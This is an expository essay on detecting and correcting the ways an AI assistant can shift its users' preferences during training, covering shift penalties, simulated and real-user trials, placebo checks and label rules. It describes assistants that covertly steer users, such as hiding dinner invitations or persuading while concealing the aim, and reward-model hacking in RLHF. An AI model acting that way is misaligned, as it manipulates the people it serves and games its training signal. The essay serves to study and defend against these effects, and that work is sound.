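As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test of a shift penalty on a language model or on real users. The closest recent proposal, by Kanwal and Tran, is a mathematical sketch without an experiment. Several methods that developers use with language models sound similar but penalize something else.

The most common penalty on change in training is the KL constraint in RLHF. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, it limits how far training can move a model from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. It doesn't restrict changes in the people who talk to the model, so a chatbot can stay very close to its reference model and still change what its users want, particularly if the reference model would have changed their preferences too.

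*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) describes a method that changes penalties during training. A language model reviews the policy's responses, identifies bad patterns that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes penalties for them. A judge then applies these penalties to every response. In tests on clinical counseling and creative writing, this let training continue longer before quality declined. A developer might use it to penalize responses that urge users to drop their friends. But the penalties apply to patterns in the text, so they would miss a preference that shifts over months of individually harmless replies.

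A shift penalty would be most relevant when training on real users' reactions, because those reactions depend on whatever preferences the users have by the time they react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a system with three reward models. One predicts whether a user will give a response a "love" reaction, another scores helpfulness, and the third detects harmful responses. None measures whether users' preferences have changed.

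Adding a fourth reward model would not be enough to adapt the 2022 method to a chatbot. A user's next message isn't a pick from a slate, so the choice model doesn't apply, and a chatbot that replies at random wouldn't be a useful baseline. A developer could instead randomly assign users to different versions of the chatbot, ask them the same trade-off questions every few weeks, and train a network to predict how each version changes their answers. A plain, neutral version could serve as the baseline. The trial in which Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth had roughly this design. Carroll and colleagues expect that learning how real users' preferences change might take far more data, and more varied data, than their simulation did.

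## Checking a correction and reading conflicting results

Carroll and colleagues could tell how well their penalty worked because they had written their simulated users' preferences themselves. A developer working with real users can check a correction only against the answers the correction already uses. Before she relies on it, she should test it both on users whose preferences she has shifted by a known amount and on users whose preferences should not have changed.

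### Planting a shift in simulated users

Suppose the developer simulates 1,000 users who all have the lopsided calendar (8 for work, 3 for friends). Everyone's weight on work drifts from 0.4 to 0.5 for ordinary reasons, and the assistant then pushes it to 0.8 for a random 500 of them. The developer estimates the gap between each user's later rating and corrected score, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1 point. She flags everyone whose estimated gap exceeds 1 point.

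When she corrects using recorded preferences, the gap averages 0.5 points for users whose preferences the assistant left unchanged and 2.0 for those whose preferences it shifted. She misses about 79 of the 500 planted shifts and raises about 154 false alarms. When she estimates untreated preferences from control users instead, the averages are 0 and 1.5, so she misses about 154 shifts and raises about 79 false alarms. Raising the first method's threshold to 1.5 points would make the two methods perform alike, but she knows to add the half point only because she planted the drift. With real users, she would need a control group to measure it.

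Asking about alternatives does much worse. Users at 0.8 prefer their own calendar by 1.8 points to the one that scores 5 for work and 6 for friends, so with the same random error only about 18 of the 500 choose the alternative. Users at 0.5 have no preference between the two, so about 250 of them choose it. If a developer treated that choice as a warning, most of the warnings would be about users the assistant had not changed.

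A shift penalty applies to policies rather than individual ratings, so she has to train several assistants on the simulated users and count how many still shift preferences. The assistant in the earlier example would still shift them if the three scores had equal weights. She should also count the useful suggestions that the penalty suppresses.

A method that flagged every user would find everyone whose preferences the system had changed, so the simulation also needs users whose ratings rose for other reasons, namely a better calendar, new information or a more generous use of the scale.

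### Three ways preferences could move

These counts depend on how the simulated preferences move. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turn three effects from psychology into update rules. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, *p* is the user's preferences, *q* is the item she receives, and her rating is their inner product, here with some noise. The step size γ sets how fast she changes:

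mere exposure: new *p* = *p* + γ(*q* − *p*)

operant conditioning: new *p* = *p* + γ|*s*|(±*q* − *p*)

hedonic adaptation: new *p* = *p* + γ(*p*₀ − *p*)

Mere exposure means that people come to like what they see often. Suppose the assistant offers only work events, written as the item (1, 0), and γ is 0.1. After six updates, the user's weight on work has risen from 0.40 to 0.68, and her rating of the lopsided calendar from 5.0 to 6.4. Mere exposure would make her like an item more even if she disliked it at first, whereas in Dean and Morgenstern's model her preferences would move away from that item. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra showing of an invented product raised its rating by about 0.2 on a seven-point scale. The increase was only 0.03 when the showing drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

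In operant conditioning, what matters is surprise, *s*, which compares the latest rating with a weighted average of earlier ones. A good surprise moves the user toward the item (+*q*) and a bad one moves her toward its opposite (−*q*). If a month turns out half a point better than she is used to, *s* is the arctangent of 0.5, about 0.46, and her rating of the same calendar rises from 5.0 to 5.14. If the month is half a point worse, her rating falls to 4.40. (The printed formula for surprise has its sign reversed, so a developer should follow the description in the text.)

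Ratings in this model rise and fall in waves. The user's enthusiasm grows until she expects it, then a small disappointment sets off a decline, and she ends up bored with everything before the cycle restarts. A developer who measures preferences only at the start and the end could get similar measurements and miss a large swing between them. Curmei and colleagues know of no such waves in the psychological literature and accept that the waves may be a sign of a flaw in the model.

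Hedonic adaptation moves a user's preferences back toward a fixed baseline, *p*₀, whatever the user receives. If her weight on work has been moved to 0.8 and her baseline is 0.4, six updates lower the weight to 0.61 and her rating from 7.0 to 6.1. A developer who measures later therefore finds a smaller shift. But if mere exposure continues with a step size of 0.1 and hedonic adaptation has a step size of 0.05, the weight settles at 0.8. The shift then lasts as long as the assistant keeps offering work and fades once it stops, so the developer should measure preferences before removing the assistant.

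The experiments behind this third rule mostly measured fading pleasure in something that stayed the same. In one, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. The simulation should therefore include users who tire of a calendar that really is better, to check that the correction doesn't count their falling ratings as a worse outcome.

Curmei and colleagues did not test any of these rules on data from a working recommender, but they derive predictions that a developer could check against her own logs. Under mere exposure, ratings should stay fairly steady while the content changes, and under operant conditioning they should oscillate. She should then test the correction on all three kinds of user, including those it was not designed for. Curmei and colleagues criticize an early version of the shift penalty for borrowing a theory of how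 people choose their preferences without discussing whether it applies to recommenders. Even if a penalty works for users who fit that theory, it may fail for those who don't.

They also built a recommender that makes a good test case. It offers only items in the direction in which the user's preferences have just moved. With mere exposure, it achieved higher ratings and more varied consumption than a standard rule that gives the best possible trade-off between the two when preferences are fixed. It did this by pushing people from one taste to the next, so a correction that gives it a high score has failed. The result also shows that a varied calendar doesn't prove that an assistant has left its user's preferences alone.

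### Planting a shift in real people

Simulated users behave only as the developer imagined, so a team that can afford it should also test a correction on people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side, and it changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. A developer could run a similar trial with an assistant that favors morning or evening exercise, for example, and give the ratings to an analyst who doesn't know which version each person used. If the analyst finds no difference in preferences, the correction may have missed a change that the assistant caused.

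People don't always adopt a planted shift, though. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) secretly altered Swedish voters' answers to a political questionnaire to support the opposing side, then asked the voters to explain them. The voters corrected some of the altered answers they had to explain, but only 22%, and 92% accepted a summary that placed them on the opposing side. Their voting intentions moved by an average of 15.9 mm on a 100 mm line, compared with 1.7 mm in a group with unaltered answers.

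*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used the same trick in Argentina, and voting intentions did not change. A correction that detected no shift in those intentions would have been right, so the developer needs a separate measure of whether the shift happened, such as a choice with real consequences. She should also plant only harmless preferences, with consent, and explain everything at the end, as Hall and colleagues did.

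### A system that should change nothing

A method that finds every planted shift may also find shifts that aren't there. To check for this, the developer runs the whole correction on a placebo, a version of the system that should not change preferences. For the scheduling assistant, this could be a calendar that looks the same but only displays what the user enters. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* suggests a related design, in which a system makes predictions about a person but never shows them or acts on them.

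The placebo group's answers can still change, because answering questions repeatedly may affect them. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked people whether sets of faces looked more happy or more sad. People leaned slightly toward one answer at first, but the lean disappeared in later rounds, before they had seen any AI responses. If the placebo group's preferences seem to shift by 0.4 points, the developer should look for the cause before she subtracts 0.4 from the assistant's result, because subtracting is safe only if the same error affects both groups equally.

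To check whether the placebo made practically no difference, the developer should run an equivalence test. A result that is not statistically significant isn't enough, because the study may have been too small to detect a change. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) illustrate the test in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. Before collecting data, they decided that a difference of less than 3.7 points on a 100-point scale would be too small to matter. They estimated the effect of telling people that they were talking to an AI at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. Because the whole interval lies between −3.7 and 3.7, they could conclude that telling people made practically no difference.

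For a placebo calendar, the developer might set the limits at half a point in either direction. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 and the true difference is zero, she needs about 275 people in the placebo group and 275 in the comparison group for an 80% chance of passing.

A small team can run a simpler check with the two sets of trade-off answers that users gave before they started using the system. If the team treats the second set as if users had given it after months of use, the correction should find no shift. This check catches noise and mistakes in the analysis, but not errors that build up over six months.

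### Giving control users the same information

Suppose the correction passes these tests and gives a weight on work of 0.8 for treated users and 0.5 for control users. Some of the gap may come from what treated users learned. To find out how much, the developer can give a random half of the control users the same facts and then ask everyone the trade-off questions again.

If the informed control users move to 0.65, information explains half of the gap. They would also judge the lopsided calendar 0.9 points better than the alternative, while uninformed control users see no difference. If the informed users stay at 0.5, adaptation becomes a more likely explanation, provided their answers to a few factual questions show that they understood and believed what they read.

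The result still isn't certain, because reading about something is not the same as living through it. A user who has led a team for six months knows things about leadership that someone who hasn't can't learn from a paragraph. The test can also err the other way. If the assistant told users only about the benefits of work, control users who read the same one-sided facts may adopt the treated users' weight, and the shift will look like harmless learning.

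The developer should therefore add a second round that gives both groups full information, including what the assistant left out, such as the number of dinner invitations it declined. If treated users then drop from 0.8 to 0.7, part of their shift depended on their not having that information.

### Telling users how the assistant influenced them

The other test is whether a user still accepts her new preferences once she knows how she got them. This test has a basis in the philosophy of autonomy. *Autonomy and Personal History* (Christman, 1991) holds that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it developed. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's conditions. A desire meets them only if the person did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything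 that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

To apply this, the developer uses the assistant's logs to write each treated user a short history. One user might read that the assistant declined 31 dinner invitations without showing them to her and always listed work events first. The developer then asks her whether she would have objected at the time, and whether she wants to keep caring this much about work.

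The history has to be specific. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. It moved their attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 without any disclosure and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. The shift fell to 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included persuading them and hiding this aim. Labels also made no significant difference in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read messages. Telling the scheduling user that an AI made her calendar would be just as uninformative, since she already knows that.

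These disclosures came before or during the attempt to persuade, so they suggest that a warning weakens influence, but not that an explanation months later will undo it. Seeing the instructions also made people think less of the campaign behind the chatbot. A user may likewise reject her new preferences because she is annoyed with the assistant, so the developer should ask separately about her preferences and her annoyance, and repeat the questions a week later.

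Some answers will fall between acceptance and rejection. In a later version of his account, Christman asks whether the person would feel alienated from a value after reflecting on how she came to hold it. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that it is unclear whether mild alienation counts, or only alienation deep enough to make someone want to be rid of the value. The developer faces the same question when a user says she is a little sad about her friends but would not go back. The developer should offer graded answers and decide beforehand which ones count as endorsement.

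### When the standards of endorsement have changed too

Even a user's clear endorsement may prove little, because the assistant may have shaped the judgment behind it. Bruckner's test had the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that checking that judgment by a further one raises the same problem, and so on without end. Christman himself objected to a similar test by the philosopher Robert Young, because a person can be conditioned so severely that they still identify with a desire after learning where it came from.

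He answers by requiring that nothing has distorted her reflection. That may be enough for a philosophical definition, but a developer who could establish that the assistant had not distorted a user's reflection would hardly need the test. People can also object to something and still keep it. In Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues' *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), writers objected to many of the ways AI changed how they came across, yet preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about the changes.

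Some philosophers would require less. *Autonomy and History* describes Mikhail Valdman's view that a desire's origins don't matter if the person has deliberately decided the desire is worth keeping. The paper argues that even this is too demanding, because many autonomous desires have neither proper origins nor the backing of such a decision. Valdman's view makes the disclosure test simpler, but it doesn't protect users from an assistant that has changed how they decide which desires are worth keeping.

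A developer can reduce the problem by using standards the assistant has not influenced. In the first interview, she can ask users which kinds of influence they would accept, such as reminders, persuasion or hiding some options. She can also show the treated users' histories to control users and ask whether they would accept such a change in themselves. If 70% of treated users endorse the change and only 25% of control users would, the assistant may have changed the treated users' standards as well as their preferences. But treated users may also have learned something from living with the change, so the difference is a reason to give their endorsement less weight, but not to treat it as disapproval.

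A rejection is easier to interpret. If a user learns how her new preferences arose and rejects them, despite everything that might incline her to keep them, the developer should not use them as the standard for her rating.

### What each method would report

The table applies when only one cause is raising a user's rating and the developer hasn't added any of the extra checks, such as anchoring vignettes or the information test.

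| What happened | Recorded preferences | Control users | Unexperienced alternatives | Shift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better outcome | Better outcome, no shift | Better outcome, no shift | User prefers her outcome | No penalty |
| Learning | Preference shift (false alarm) | Preference shift (false alarm) | User prefers her outcome | Penalty for informing her |
| Adaptation | Preference shift, mixed with natural change | Preference shift, on average | User prefers her outcome (shift missed) | Penalty, if her choices reveal the shift |
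| Scale recalibration | Preference shift (false alarm) | Higher ratings, same outcome effect | Same choice as before | No penalty if it learns from choices |
| Drift shared by the whole population | No shift, if the record came after the drift | No shift | User prefers her outcome (shift missed) | No penalty |

Asking about alternatives gives the same answer whether the cause is a better outcome, learning or adaptation, so it should never be the only method. Recorded preferences and control users both wrongly flag learning as a problem, so learning could still be the explanation when both methods flag one. The information test is the best way to tell the second row from the third.

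In the last row, all four methods can give the same wrong answer. Suppose that over several years, AI assistants of all kinds have raised the weight almost everyone puts on work from 0.4 to 0.8. A new user arrives with a weight of 0.8, and the developer records it as her baseline. Control users also have a weight of 0.8, and the user's comparisons of calendars show the same weight. A network trained on recent choices will estimate the natural weight as 0.8. Every method therefore puts the lopsided calendar 1.8 points ahead, although people with their earlier preferences would have put it 0.6 points behind.

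The methods' agreement isn't independent confirmation, because they all rely on people whom the same influence has reached. *Can an AI Evaluate a Mind It Has Already Helped Change?* argues similarly that later assessments of a system's predictions aren't independent just because someone makes them separately. A new questionnaire can't serve as an outside check if AI has spent weeks shaping how the person answering it describes herself.

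If the drift begins after the developer has recorded users' preferences, she can detect it from the record. But control users will have drifted too, so she will probably attribute it to ordinary life. She may be right, since a recession could make everyone care more about work even without AI. To separate the AI's effect from other causes, she can compare places that adopted assistants at different times, or repeat survey questions from before assistants were common. Both comparisons are weak because places and decades differ in many other ways.

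### Turning three verdicts into a training label

An RLHF label usually records which of two results is better. The scheduling user's calendar scores −0.6 by her baseline preferences, 0 by her untreated ones and +1.8 by her current ones, so the three verdicts don't give a single label.

The developer can withhold the label, so that this comparison has no effect on training. Besides shrinking the dataset, this removes the cases that matter most, because verdicts conflict mainly where the assistant has changed people. Training then doesn't penalize the behavior that changed them. The developer should track how often verdicts conflict. If one version of the assistant produces conflicting verdicts for 5% of users and the next for 15%, the new version may be shifting preferences more, even if its remaining labels look excellent.

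She can also keep the label but lower its weight. She first has to decide which calendar the label favors. The simple average of the three verdicts is +0.4, which favors the lopsided calendar, although only the preferences that the assistant induced support it. Alternatively, she can give the reward model a probability. The standard formula converts a lead of *d* points to 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*d*)), so if one rating point counts as one unit, the three verdicts become 0.35, 0.50 and 0.86. Their average is 0.57, which is much weaker support for the lopsided calendar than the 0.86 from current preferences alone.

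Lowering the weight of labels doesn't remove a bias that runs in the same direction for everyone. A thousand labels with a weight of 0.2 have as much influence as 200 ordinary ones. If no other comparisons bear on the same question, the reward model will learn much the same preference for crowded calendars whatever the weight, because no other data counters the bias.

Reporting a range, from −0.6 to +1.8, is the most honest option and keeps the disagreement visible. But training can't use a range directly, so someone has to decide how to resolve each kind of conflict, which takes time and lets them pick whichever end of the range suits them. Always training on the lowest verdict would avoid both problems, but it would hold users to their old preferences whenever those are the least favorable.

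When the verdicts have different signs, the best default is to withhold the label and report the range. The developer can then run the information and disclosure tests on a sample of these cases. If informed control users prefer the assistant's calendar by 0.9 points, and treated users endorse the change by standards they set beforehand, she has good reason to restore a label favoring that calendar. When the signs agree, she can keep the label and use the smallest lead. For example, the balanced calendar, which scores 7 on both, beats the one that scores 5 and 6 by 1.4, 1.5 and 1.8 points, so 1.4 is a safe value.

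Corrected labels may also make a product less popular. When Röttger and colleagues trained reward models to reduce the distortions that writers objected to, users accepted the resulting text less often. A developer who judges the correction by user acceptance will be tempted to undo it.

### A minimum protocol for a small team

A team with a few hundred users and no research staff can manage the following:

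1. Before launch, write down the reference preferences and the rule for conflicting verdicts.
2. Ask new users the trade-off questions twice, a week or two apart, along with ratings of two imaginary calendars, one balanced and one that favors friends.
3. Let a lottery decide which newcomers wait for the assistant. About 140 people in the waiting group leave 126 after a tenth have dropped out, enough to detect an average difference of half a point between two calendars.
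4. Run the analysis on simulated users with a planted shift, and on the two sets of answers from before anyone used the assistant.
5. At the end of the waiting period, give both groups the same facts, hide where each calendar came from, and have both groups judge both calendars.
6. Report all three verdicts, and withhold training labels where their signs differ.

If the team can't manage even a waiting group, it should keep steps 1, 2, 4 and 6 and report only the baseline and current verdicts. It should then avoid training on ratings given more than a few weeks after a user started, because it can't tell how much the user's preferences would have changed without the system.

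### A fuller protocol for a large developer

A large developer can randomly assign people to five groups. Two groups use the assistant, and one of them receives the history of the assistant's influence at the end. Two groups go without the assistant, and one of them receives the information that treated users gained. The fifth group uses the placebo. The trial needs about 1,530 people, or 306 per group, which leaves about 275 per group after a tenth drop out. It should last as long as the period that users' later ratings cover, and include trade-off questions every month to detect waves and fading shifts in preferences.

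Before the trial, the developer tests the analysis on simulated users who follow each of the three patterns and on the recommender that pushes people from taste to taste. She also runs a short trial with a harmless planted shift. Before she sees any results, she publishes the reference preferences, the rule for labels and the limits for the placebo test. Outside analysts do the scoring without knowing who was in which group.

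If she uses a shift penalty, she trains with several strengths and tests the resulting assistants on new volunteers, since the user model behind the penalty may be wrong. After launch, she withholds the assistant from a small random group of newcomers and regularly replaces the group with new people. She also tracks the share of withheld labels from one version to the next. She should store each year's first interviews unchanged, because in ten years they may be the only record of what people wanted before using the next generation of assistants.
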